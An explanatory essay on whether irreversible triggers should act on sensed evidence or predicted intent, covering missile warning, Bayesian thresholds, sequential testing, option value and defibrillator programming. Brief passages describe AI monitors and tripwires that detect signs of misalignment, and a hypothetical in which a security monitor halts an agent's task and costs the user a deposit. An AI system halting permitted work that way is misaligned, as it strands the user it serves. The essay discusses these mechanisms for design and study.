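# Acting on sensed physical evidence or on predicted intent in high-stakes AI triggers

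## What is the difference between sensed evidence and predicted intent?

Some automated and AI-assisted systems can start irreversible actions, such as a missile launch, a shot or the deletion of data, and the evidence they act on may differ greatly. A heat sensor on a satellite detects the exhaust of a missile that has just left the ground. An analyst's model uses troop movements, radio traffic and speeches to estimate a high probability that a rival state is preparing to strike. The sensor measures something that is already happening, while the model forecasts something that the rival may still decide not to do. Governments ask for such forecasts. *Combating Surprise*, a CIA article on analytic method, lists whether Russia will invade Ukraine and whether Iraq will invade Kuwait among the questions that analysts face.

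Waiting for the heat sensor to detect an attack leaves a government less time to respond, perhaps none, but acting on the model's prediction risks attacking a state that would never have struck. Police forces, armies and companies that run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software) face a similar choice.

### Basic terms

A *trigger* is a rule that starts an action once a human, a machine, or both together judge that a stated condition holds. An *irreversible action* is one whose main harm nobody can undo if the action proves mistaken. Firing a bullet at someone is irreversible, but blocking a payment is not, because the bank can release the payment later, even if the customer lost an hour over it.

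*Sensed physical evidence* is a measurement of something that has happened or is happening, such as heat, shock, contact or a changed file. A changed file counts because the change has already happened on a disk, regardless of anyone's intent. *Predicted intent* is an inference about what a person, a state or an AI system will do, based on signs that come before the act.

Triggers fail in two ways. In a *false alarm*, the system or its operator judges that the condition holds when no harmful event is under way or coming. In a *missed event*, a harmful event occurs and the trigger catches it too late or not at all.

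### Four stages at which a trigger can act

Anyone who does harm must first have the means to do it. This capability stage is often the easiest to measure early. Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, describes in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) how analysts record the strength, location and readiness of foreign forces long before any crisis. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a permission to delete files or a dangerous skill that shows up in tests. Carnegie Endowment (2024) would place tripwires for AI developers at the appearance of such skills. Capability is weak evidence of intent, since most armies that could attack a neighbour do not.

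In the late 1940s American analysts began to keep lists of activities that might precede a war, such as mobilization, units leaving their home stations, the requisition of transport and unusual secrecy. A satellite can photograph many of these preparations, so the evidence of them may itself be physical, but the attack remains an inference. Grabo calls an indication a symptom of what may occur. Political signs are weaker than military ones, because a government needs few political steps before an attack and can easily fake them. Military signs can also mislead. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) recounts how Russia made its build-up look like training exercises before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Even so, Grabo holds that a sudden, massive build-up beyond any defensive need makes an intention to use force probable and is dangerous to ignore.

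When the act starts, there is an event to measure, such as a missile in flight, a door forced by an intruder, or the first files lost after an agent sends a delete command. The last stage is the effect, when the warhead has exploded or the archive is empty. Evidence is usually strongest at this stage, but a trigger can only limit further damage or retaliate.

Evidence tends to improve from stage to stage, but less time remains to act on it. The *decision deadline* is the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. It varies by case. A guard may be able to stop an intruder after the door gives way, but a country without missile defences cannot stop a missile after launch. John Bird, a former US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, said that a warning that comes too late "is not warning, it is entertainment" (quoted in Proctor, 2023, *(Re)defining Warning*).

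Proctor also shows that the usual labels match the stages only loosely. In the Cold War, strategic warning meant notice before an attack, ideally during the preparations, and tactical warning meant notice that the attack had begun, at any point between launch and impact. That distinction matched the one between predicted intent and sensed evidence fairly well. More recent usage puts tactical warning "days to weeks" ahead of a threat, which makes it a short-term forecast. An official who receives a tactical warning therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether anything has been launched.

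### Four kinds of device

Engineers and AI researchers use several names for devices that contain a trigger. These names describe how a device works but not how good its evidence is.

| Device | What it detects | What it does | Can anyone undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire | The crossing of a condition fixed in advance | Sounds an alarm or shuts a system down | Usually, by a reset or restart |
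| Dead-man switch | The absence of an expected signal | Whatever its builder chose: brakes a train, erases a disk | Brakes release; an erased disk may be gone for good |
| Circuit breaker | A measured quantity, such as electric current, above a limit | Interrupts the activity | Usually, once the cause has gone |
| AI monitor | Signs in an AI agent's reasoning, internal activity or actions | Raises an alert or blocks an action | Often, but a block can cause losses that are permanent |

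The original tripwire is a cord that detects physical contact. *Tripwire*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by plex and Dakara, defines the term in AI safety as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and automatically shuts the system down. A misaligned system pursues goals its makers did not want. A sign of misalignment may be an act already committed, such as copying a forbidden file, or a line of reasoning that hints at a future act. The term therefore covers both mechanisms that respond to an event and mechanisms that respond to a prediction.

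A dead-man switch is weak evidence of what has happened because it acts on the absence of a signal. If a train driver collapses and releases the pedal, the brakes come on, but the pedal also rises if the driver shifts in the seat. A radio signal can stop because of a flat battery, a broken cable, a tunnel or a software update. The
switch detects that the signal has stopped, and any conclusion that someone has died or that an enemy has destroyed a command post is an inference. Most of the other possible explanations are harmless. A wrong inference hardly matters with train brakes, since a needless stop delays the train by a few minutes. If the same switch triggers an irreversible action, a flat battery could cause a disaster.

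An AI monitor can run into the same problem even though it mostly just stops things. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an AI assistant to secure a rented flat, and the assistant pays a holding deposit with the user's permission. The user forfeits the deposit if the application is not completed. The letting agency's AI agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, far more than the user agreed to share. A security monitor detects the violation and halts the whole process, as its rules require, and the user loses the deposit. A human applicant could have negotiated with the agency or accepted the loss of privacy to get the flat, but the monitor gave the user no chance to do either.

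The example is hypothetical, but it bears on a remedy designers often use, the *interim step*, which is a reversible action, such as a pause, that a system takes while it seeks confirmation. Whether a pause is reversible depends on what else is running during it. When an irreversible loss is at stake, Bhatia and Neuman want the system to consult the user before aborting. They want it to show what is done, what is pending and what cannot be undone, and to let the user choose which loss to accept. They concede that the user may be asleep or offline.

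### A difference of degree

Sensors detect physical signals rather than attacks. The satellite in the opening example detects infrared radiation, and processing on board picks out what the U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared System* fact sheet calls "detected events". Spaceflight101's *SBIRS Satellite Overview* notes that the same instruments pick up large wildfires, volcanic eruptions and debris falling back into the atmosphere. To conclude that a hot spot is an attack, somebody must infer that the source is a rocket, that the rocket is a weapon and that it is coming this way. The analyst's model depends on more inferences: that the reports of troop movements are accurate, that the movements are not an exercise, that the leaders have decided on war and will not change their minds, and that the target is the one the model predicts.

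The number of inferences between the reading and the claim gives a rough measure of the difference. If every link has to hold, the probability of the claim is the product of the probabilities of the links, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

P(claim) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each inference in a chain has a 90 percent chance of being right, a chain of three has a 73 percent chance of being right throughout, and a chain of six has a 53 percent chance. These figures are only illustrative, and counting inferences can mislead, because a single inference with a 50 percent chance of being right is less reliable than that chain of six. A blurred radar echo may deserve less trust than a forecast based on a captured order of battle and an intercepted command.

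Extra evidence strengthens a link only if it has a separate source. *Independent confirmation* is a second piece of evidence that would not be wrong for the same reason as the first. Grabo warns that a report can seem independently confirmed when it reaches an analyst through several channels that appear unconnected but share one origin. Similarly, several sensors can be wrong together because of a *common-cause failure*, a single fault or deception that affects them all.

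Warnings cannot be sharply divided into certain and uncertain. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War that sorting warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" gives policymakers a false sense of security, and that the search for certainty can itself have dire consequences. This argument counts equally against treating sensed evidence as proof and against forbidding all action until proof arrives.

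A claim about a present event is also easier to check than a forecast of intent, and for irreversible actions this difference probably matters more than the length of the chain. Soon after a missile warning, people can usually see whether a missile arrived and compare the recorded heat reading with other instruments' records. A forecast of intent can be right about the intention even if the event doesn't happen. Early in the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed the attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Grabo writes that several of the warnings that reached the Dutch were valid when their source gave them. They looked false when nothing happened, and the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces for the real attack on 10 May 1940.

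Acting on the forecast makes it even harder to test. A large mobilization may deter an attack that was coming or provoke one that was not. Grabo observes that if the attack never comes, analysts can rarely show that the warning averted it. A pre-emptive strike is the extreme case because it destroys the launchers whose use could have confirmed the prediction.

### Can anyone confirm an intention afterwards?

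Bhatia and Neuman turn this difficulty into a general argument about security checks that must allow or block an action proposed by an AI agent. Such a check can test whether the action would follow the rules, such as staying within a budget and touching only permitted files, or whether it is what the user wanted. The question about rules has a definite answer, and after the action anyone can look up whether the agent overspent. Intent, they write, "has no such after", because it is a state of the user's mind, which nobody else can observe. Feedback does not reveal it either, because people who like how things turned out tend to say that this is what they wanted, so their approval measures tolerance of the result.

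Bhatia and Neuman argue that intent has no formal definition, so a check has nothing to match. Their argument does not depend on computability, unlike that of other researchers who have appealed to Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can decide every non-trivial question about what programs do. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a system should report a plain pass or fail on the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain estimate of intent. The required estimate should be higher for actions that are harder to reverse. They admit that designers would need to compare past estimates with the actual intent to set this threshold well, and that designers don't know the actual intent.

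Courts have long treated a person's state of mind as a fact. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), an England and Wales Court of Appeal case, company directors had borrowed from the public, saying that the money would pay for building work, horses and vans, and the supply of fish, when they wanted it for pressing debts. Their lawyers argued that a statement of intention was not a statement of fact. Lord Justice Bowen disagreed, saying that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", and that it is very difficult to prove but still a fact if it can be ascertained. The judges determined the directors' intention from their answers under cross-examination and from the company's finances, which the board had openly discussed.

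Seven years later, in *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered letters as evidence of intent. A widow claimed on her husband's life insurance, but the insurers said the body was that of another man, Frederick Walters, who had written home from Wichita that he was about to leave with Hillmon. The Court held that the jury should have heard the letters. It reasoned that others can know a person's state of mind only through its outward signs, and that words written at the time are good evidence of it. It trusted later recollection less, even the person's own. Confessions call for similar caution because they also rely on memory, and people may have other motives for making them.

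Later conduct, documents and testimony can support a finding about intent, sometimes a very firm one. Bhatia and Neuman write about what a user wants from an assistant, which may be vague even to the user. Their argument goes too far if it is read as a rule for every kind of intention. A plan to attack is often more definite, and it leaves traces such as orders, stockpiles, and the attack itself if it comes. Yet the traces can be thin. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators pieced together Saddam Hussein's aims for weapons of mass destruction largely from interviews with former officials. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of their report, says that the regime had no formal written plan to revive the weapons after sanctions. Saddam's lieutenants understood the goal from long association with him and a few spoken remarks, so the lack of a document proved little either way.

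Courts also have more time to establish intent than a trigger does. Judges hear witnesses months or years after the act and can order a new trial. A trigger has to work before the decision deadline, when there is no later conduct or confession to use as evidence. At that moment predicted intent is an estimate, even if a historian could one day settle the question.

Some designers of AI agents avoid estimating intent by asking for it in advance. In the scheme that *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes, whoever starts a session declares the task, the files and actions it may involve, and anything off limits. The system then compares each proposed action with the declaration, which can only narrow the agent's existing permissions. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) likewise defines intent by the content of the request rather than by an unobservable state of mind. Both approaches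 let a machine apply rules that an auditor can check, instead of inferring what someone is thinking. However, a signed approval proves only that a key was used to delegate authority, not that the human intended the particular effect that followed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "intent gap". Asking for intent also depends on honest declarations, which an enemy is not willing to give.

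### Whether a human or a machine decides

Whether a trigger acts on sensed evidence or predicted intent is a separate question from who gives the final order, though debates about automated weapons and AI agents often confuse the two. A machine can act on a measurement, as a circuit breaker does, or on a prediction, as a monitor does when it blocks an agent for what its reasoning suggests it will do next. A human can also act on either. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* describes an arrangement in which satellite data go to military commands, which determine any response, but their involvement does not change how likely it is that a patch of heat is a missile.

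Human judgement can add something if the person has information the machine lacks and time to use it, but often the person has neither. Grabo found that top officials usually judge from less detail than their analysts and rely more on preconceptions, and that people tend to assume a rival will behave as they would. Bhatia and Neuman point to warning fatigue in software, where users who see too many confirmation requests learn to approve them without reading them.

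*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) proposes letting a component that can fabricate influence which action an AI system suggests, but never which action it executes. A fixed, predictable program carries out only what a person has confirmed. Wu has built such a system for answering business questions, and offers the extension to actions as an untested hypothesis. The rule guards against an invented command but does not improve the evidence behind the command. If an officer confirms a strike because a model predicts an attack, the program will execute exactly what the officer approved, even though the officer acted on a guess.

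## How sure must a trigger be, and how long should it wait?

The person or program that gives the final order needs some idea of how probable the harmful event must be to justify acting. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a way to set this threshold by comparing the harm from acting unnecessarily with the harm from failing to act when necessary.

### The threshold for acting

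Let p be the probability that a harmful event is real, C_F the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_M the cost of missing a real event. An operator who acts makes a mistake only if there is no event, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_F. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_M. Acting is the better choice if its expected cost is no higher:

(1 − p) × C_F ≤ p × C_M

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

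p ≥ C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the operator should act once the threat is 50 percent likely to be real. If a miss is nine times as harmful, 10 percent is enough. Elkan (2001) derives this threshold for programs that sort cases into two classes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and points out that it can be right to act as if something improbable were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would bear the whole loss if the payment were fraudulent.

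*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to an AI system that helps decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the standard allocation sequence. In the main results, wrongly removing a kidney counts as half as bad as wrongly keeping it. A kidney therefore stays in the sequence only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two thirds.

The simple formula assumes that a correct action has no cost and prevents all the harm. If the action prevents only part of the harm, C_M should include only that part. If a flood warning would save half the people in a valley, C_M is the loss of that half, because the others would die either way. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A planner might count the deaths in a missed flood as a cost and the same lives as a benefit of a correct evacuation. This double counting can roughly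 halve the threshold.

### From an alarm to a probability

To use the threshold, an operator has to turn an alarm into a probability, and Bayes' rule does this most simply with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it is real divided by the probability that it is not, so odds of one to one mean 50 percent. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

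The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not real.

A hypothetical sensor checks once an hour for a harmful event. The prior odds of the event, before anyone looks at the sensor, are one to a million in any hour, or about one event every 114 years. The sensor detects 99 percent of real events and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of hours without one. An alarm is therefore 990 times as likely when the event is happening as when it isn't (0.99 ÷ 0.001). One alarm raises the odds to 990 to a million, a probability of about 0.1 percent.

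That figure is low, despite the sensor's accuracy, because real events are so rare. In a million hours the sensor detects about one real event and gives about 1,000 false alarms, or one every six weeks. People who overlook the base rate, which is how often the event happens, mistake the sensor's accuracy for the probability that an alarm is real. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives an example from the search for extraterrestrial signals. In it, ten signals in a million are artificial, and an algorithm classifies 99.9 percent of both artificial and natural signals correctly. A flagged signal then has about a 1 percent chance of being extraterrestrial, though someone who ignored the base rate would put the chance at 99.9 percent.

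A second alarm from an equally accurate sensor multiplies the odds by another 990 if the two sensors' errors are independent, which brings the probability to about 50 percent. A third such alarm raises it to about 99.9 percent.

Base rates matter just as much when the alarm comes from an AI model. Engineers may train a model to recognise attack preparations using examples of which half are real and half are harmless. If the model then gives a new case a 99 percent probability of being real, that figure is correct only where half of all cases are real. Elkan proves a formula for moving from one base rate to another, and at a base rate of one in a million the 99 percent becomes about 0.01 percent. The correction assumes that real and harmless cases still look as they did in the training set, but an enemy who knows how the model detects preparations will try to make the real ones look different.

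Bayes' rule also shows how much a missing signal is worth as evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a model to help an intelligence analyst decide whether to alert a leader now or wait for the next signal, and applies it to the ten days before Pearl Harbor. On 26 November 1941 the US Navy picked up the last radio signals that it attributed to Japan's aircraft carriers. American analysts then reported several times that there was no indication of fleet movement. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat the silence as a reading with its own likelihood ratio. An American study from March 1941 had raised the possibility that a raiding force could reach Hawaii without warning, whereas analysts regarded heavy radio traffic as normal around the Pacific islands that Japan governed under a mandate. Silence was therefore more likely if the carriers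 were heading for Hawaii than if they were near those islands. Blum and Paté-Cornell conclude that the silence carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misread.

### When sensors share a fault

Two alarms give a probability of 50 percent only if the sensors err independently. Suppose one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, such as a bug in shared software. When the first sensor gives a false alarm, the second then gives one about 10 percent of the time, instead of 0.1 percent. The second alarm therefore multiplies the odds by about 10 instead of 990, and the two alarms together give a probability of about 1 percent.

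A third or even a hundredth alarm adds almost nothing if the same fault can set off every sensor. The shared fault does this about once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often as the real event happens. For the operator to be more than 99 percent sure that the event is real, the shared fault would have to be rarer than about one hour in 100 million, or one hour in 11,000 years, and nobody can observe a system for that long. Real sensors have failed together, and adding more of the same kind does little to prevent this. This is one reason US missile warning looks for confirmation from two types of sensor that rely on different physical principles.

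Blum and Paté-Cornell treat sources that depend on each other as a single source. This keeps the analyst from counting one mistake several times, but only if the analyst knows that the sources are connected. They concede that this may be impossible when a source is unidentified, unless the analyst assumes that it is independent of all the others.

Signs of intent are usually weaker than good sensor readings and more likely to share a cause. In an invented example, a state might requisition civilian transport before 90 percent of its attacks and in 5 percent of periods without one. Seeing a requisition would then multiply the odds of an attack by 18. Starting from odds of one in a million, an analyst would need seven independent signs of that strength to be more than 99 percent sure of an attack. In a crisis the analyst would start from higher odds and need fewer signs, but they would still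 have to be independent. Mobilization, requisition and unusual secrecy are not independent, since one large exercise can produce all three.

A program that treats related signs as independent will produce overconfident estimates. Elkan describes this problem in naive Bayesian classifiers, a common type of program that makes this assumption. Their probability estimates tend to be too close to 0 or 1, although they usually rank cases in the right order. A correct ranking is enough for choosing which warning an analyst should look at first, but an irreversible action also requires an accurate probability.

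### A cheap precaution and an irreversible response

The amount of evidence needed depends on the action. If a mistaken counter-attack would start a war, and the defender could still respond later if it waited, a false alarm might be 100 times as harmful as a miss (C_F = 100 × C_M), which puts the threshold at 99 percent. For a minor precaution, such as moving staff to a shelter, a false alarm might do one ten-thousandth as much harm as a miss (C_F = C_M ÷ 10,000), so the threshold is 0.01 percent.

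| Evidence | Probability that the event is real | Take the precaution? | Make the irreversible response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading yet | 0.0001% | No | No |
| One alarm | 0.1% | Yes | No |
| Two alarms, with one false alarm in ten shared | 1% | Yes | No |
| Two independent alarms | 50% | Yes | No |
| Three independent alarms | 99.9% | Yes | Yes |

One alarm justifies sending staff to the shelter, even though about 999 in 1,000 such alarms are false. The unnecessary trips for each real event would add up to a loss of one tenth of C_M, which is less than the loss from missing the event.

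However, people who have gone to a shelter every six weeks for years may stop going. Paté-Cornell (1986) models this effect in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, where people's response to an alert depends on their memory of earlier ones. Issuing warnings sooner leaves more time for emergency action but usually produces more false alerts. C_F should therefore include both the lost hour and the harm each false alarm does to people's response to the next one.

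### When to stop looking

An operator who still has time can gather more evidence before deciding whether to act. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes a doctor's version of this choice using two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats at once if it is above the upper one, and tests first only if it is in between. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risk.

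The general method for repeated readings, the *sequential probability ratio test*, came out of a wartime complaint, which Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. The US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs, and the standard statistical advice was to fire a fixed number of rounds, say 1,000 pairs, and then count the results. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer would often see the answer after a few hundred. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Allen Wallis could not solve the problem and took it to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who published the solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

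In this test the operator multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the readings so far. If the product rises above an upper boundary, the operator accepts that the event is real, and if it falls below a lower boundary, the operator stands down. Between the boundaries the operator takes another reading. For a tolerated false-alarm probability α and a tolerated miss probability β, the boundaries are approximately:

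upper boundary = (1 − β) ÷ α

lower boundary = β ÷ (1 − α)

In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer readings on average.

The test includes readings from quiet sensors as well as alarms. In the worked example, a sensor stays quiet in only 1 percent of real events, so a quiet sensor divides the odds of a real event by about 100. If one sensor gives an alarm and a second stays quiet, the odds fall to about one in 100,000, and staff can leave the shelter. If two give alarms and a third stays quiet, the probability drops from 50 percent to 1 percent. Staff should then stay in the shelter, but the evidence falls far short of justifying the irreversible response.

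An operator can also derive the boundaries from the costs. Let J(p) be the lowest expected cost the operator can achieve at probability p, c the cost of waiting for one more reading, and p′ the probability after it. Then:

J(p) = the smallest of (1 − p) × C_F, p × C_M, and c + the expected value of J(p′)

The three terms are the losses from acting, standing down and waiting. Waiting makes sense as long as the next reading is expected to prevent more loss, by improving the decision, than the delay is expected to cause. Coleman simulates a case in which either error causes a loss of 2 and each reading a loss of 0.2. The decision maker keeps taking readings while the probability is between 0.35 and 0.57. When the loss per reading doubles, that range shrinks to 0.41–0.54, and the average number of readings falls from 1.4 to 1.2.

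### The decision deadline

Wald's original test has no time limit, but most triggers have a decision deadline, which is the time the harm would arrive minus the time the action takes to work. If a flood takes 40 minutes to reach a village and evacuation takes 30, the deadline is ten minutes after the dam breaks. Each action has its own deadline, so Blum and Paté-Cornell give each planned response a minimum lead time and count an alert that leaves less time as a miss. A precaution can also move the deadline for a larger step. If the first alarm brings buses to the village and cuts the evacuation to 15 minutes, the authorities have 25 minutes to decide instead of ten.

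Frazier and Yu's *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* proves that with a deadline, the two boundaries move towards each other over time and eventually meet, even if the decision maker doesn't know exactly when the deadline will come. Either decision therefore requires less evidence as the deadline approaches.

Frazier and Yu treat both kinds of wrong answer as equally bad, so in their model the boundaries meet at 50 percent. When one is worse than the other, the boundaries meet at C_F / (C_F + C_M), which is 99 percent for the irreversible response. A deadline removes the reason to wait for more than 99 percent, but it does not justify accepting less. An operator with two independent alarms should therefore not make the response, even with no time left.

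The time a reading takes to arrive is also uncertain. *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) studies a decision maker who can abandon a reading when its cost reaches a chosen limit. It finds that such limits do not change the expected total cost if the cost of a reading becomes known only after the reading arrives.

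### The option value of waiting

There can be a reason to delay an irreversible action even after the evidence has passed the threshold. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) derives the rule for a firm considering a factory it could not convert to another use. The firm should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that later news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. Good news doesn't enter the calculation, because it would not make the firm regret having invested.

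The rule also applies to the sensor example. After three independent alarms the probability is 99.9 percent, and the operator may act. If a fourth independent sensor is about to report, there is a 1.1 percent chance that it will give no alarm, which would lower the probability to about 91 percent, below the threshold. Having acted would then be worse than not acting by about 8.4 × C_M on average. Multiplying that loss by the 1.1 percent chance gives the value of the fourth reading, about 0.09 × C_M. The operator should therefore wait for the reading if the chance of missing the deadline while waiting is below about 9 percent. With only two alarms, the operator would not act yet anyway, so waiting loses nothing except the price of the reading.

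Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open its *option value*. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) developed the idea for decisions about nature. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

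Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now or decide later, after learning what it is worth. If X is the net benefit of development and leaving the land alone counts as zero, then:

option value = expected value of max(0, X) − max(0, expected value of X)

Suppose a dam would bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 8, each with a probability of one half. The average is a gain of 1, so a planner who looks only at the average builds it now. A planner who waits to learn the outcome builds only in the good case and expects to gain 5. The difference of 4 is the option value, and waiting is better if the delay loses less than that. The option value is never negative, because a planner who learns more can still make the choice that looked best before.

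The OECD gives three conditions for option value to exist: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. A government that predicts an attack often lacks an opportunity to learn. Waiting may bring new intelligence or show that the rival's troops have gone home. But if only the attack itself could settle the question, and it would come after the decision deadline, waiting has no option value. Bernanke similarly argues that uncertainty does not affect investors' decisions if it is unlikely to shrink soon.

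A missed event can be as irreversible as a mistaken strike, for example when a city is destroyed because its defenders waited. Waiting has option value only until the deadline, because until then the defenders can still choose to strike, whereas they can't undo a strike they have already made.

The argument holds most reliably for all-or-nothing choices such as a launch, but economists have found exceptions for choices about how much to do. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the preference for flexibility holds more widely than most had recognised, but it can fail when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

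### Guessed numbers and enormous stakes

All these results depend on their inputs, which are largely guesses for an event that has never happened, because there are no past cases to estimate them from. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* acknowledges that the evidence behind such probabilities may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy". In the worked example, two independent alarms give a 50 percent probability of attack if the prior odds are one in a million, 91 percent if they are one in 100,000, and 9 percent if they are one in ten million. At one in ten million, even three alarms give only 98.98 percent, just short of the 99.01 percent required for the irreversible response.

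A realistic model needs many more guesses than this. For Pearl Harbor, Blum and Paté-Cornell made 103 assessments to describe Japan's possible intentions, although more than half were repetitions that the model's logic required. Describing the fleet's movements would have taken about 776 more subjective probabilities, so they instead used a formula that made the carriers more likely to sail towards their target.

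With common events, engineers can avoid some of this guesswork. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a method that tests different thresholds on past cases and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The method can't be used without past cases. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* uses the deaths recorded in past wars to estimate the probability of wars of different sizes, and concludes that deaths on the scale of nuclear war pose a growing risk even as they become less probable. Its estimates for a war of that size are still extrapolated from smaller wars.

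Another difficulty arises when a missed event does more than a million times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold in the worked example then falls below the prior probability, so the operator should act before any sensor has given an alarm. The forum post *When should the fire alarm go off* reaches a milder version of this result, favouring a low threshold when real and harmless cases are hard to tell apart, underestimating the danger could be disastrous, and overestimating it does little harm. Blum and Paté-Cornell ran into the same problem with alerts that carry no penalty. An analyst would issue them immediately for the worst case, so their model requires every alert to carry a penalty.

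The condition that overreaction does little harm is reasonable for a fire alarm, but a mistaken irreversible action may be as catastrophic as the event it was meant to prevent. If a mistaken strike would start the same war that a correct strike would avert, C_F is at least as large as C_M, however large both are. The threshold is then at least 50 percent, and slight evidence cannot justify the strike. If the correct strike would avert only part of the damage, C_M is smaller and the threshold is higher. People who argue for early action because the danger is large often leave out C_F.

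This reply does not help if the estimates are biased. An official who wants to act can raise the prior or C_M until the threshold is low enough, and nobody can prove the new figure wrong. A fixed rule, such as "no response without alarms from three independent sensors", is harder to manipulate because anyone can count alarms. Similarly, in the older approach to testing that Wald's method improved on, the tester sets the tolerated rate of false alarms before seeing any data. A less rigid safeguard is to choose a range of cost ratios in advance and check whether the decision changes across that range. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* does this for kidneys, with ratios from 0.1 to 9, which correspond to thresholds from 91 percent down to 10 percent.

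A fixed rule still depends on a prior probability and a weighting of false alarms against misses, even if nobody wrote them down, so it can become wrong when circumstances change. If a crisis raises the prior odds to one in a thousand, two independent alarms already make it 99.9 percent likely that the threat is real. An operator required to wait for a third may needlessly miss the deadline. But the higher prior would be a prediction of the rival's intent, and officials who want to act could inflate it. Designers could settle this before a crisis by letting a forecast reduce the requirement from three alarms to two, but never to zero.

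## How do everyday safety devices confirm a danger before acting?

Makers of ordinary safety devices also have to decide in advance how much evidence a device needs before it acts. They have better data than nuclear planners because emergencies involving hearts, saws and switchboards are common enough for engineers to count false alarms and missed events.

### Implantable defibrillators

Surgeons place an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) under the skin of people at risk of sudden death from an abnormal heart rhythm. The device measures the time between heartbeats, usually through a wire in the heart. If the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping (ventricular fibrillation), the patient will die within minutes without an electric shock. If the lower chambers beat too fast (ventricular tachycardia), the rhythm may become deadly or stop on its own. Exercise and disorders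 of the upper chambers can also cause a fast pulse, and a shock given for one of these is a false alarm that hurts the patient and can't be undone.

The heart rate must first stay above a programmed limit for a programmed time or number of beats. Software then examines features such as how suddenly the fast rhythm began and how regular it is, to judge whether it comes from the upper chambers. For many rhythms, the device next tries a burst of rapid pacing, which is usually painless and may end the fast rhythm. If the rhythm continues, the battery charges a capacitor, which takes several seconds. The device then checks the rhythm again and delivers the shock only if the dangerous rhythm is still there; otherwise, the charge drains away harmlessly.

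Charging is an interim step that uses some battery power but does nothing to the patient. The device needs time to charge anyway, so the second check adds almost no delay. The first models lacked this check, so once charging began, they delivered the shock even if the heart had already recovered.

Doctors used to set implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) to react fast. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they believed that preventing sudden death required short detection times and low rate limits, and they accepted more needless shocks as a result. The MADIT-RIT trial, reported in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (Moss and colleagues, 2012), tested this belief. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three ways of programming the device and followed them for 1.4 years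 on average.

| Group | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 beats a minute | 250 or more | Patients given inappropriate therapy | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 1 second | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | Record only | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | Treat after 60 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds | 5% | 4.3% |

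Therapy means either pacing or a shock, and it was inappropriate if the rhythm did not come from the lower chambers. Compared with conventional programming, the high-rate setting cut the risk of a first inappropriate therapy by 79 percent and the risk of death by 55 percent. The delayed setting cut them by 76 and 44 percent, but the 44 percent reduction could be due to chance, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 70 percent reduction to a 2 percent increase. Only 71 patients died in the whole trial.

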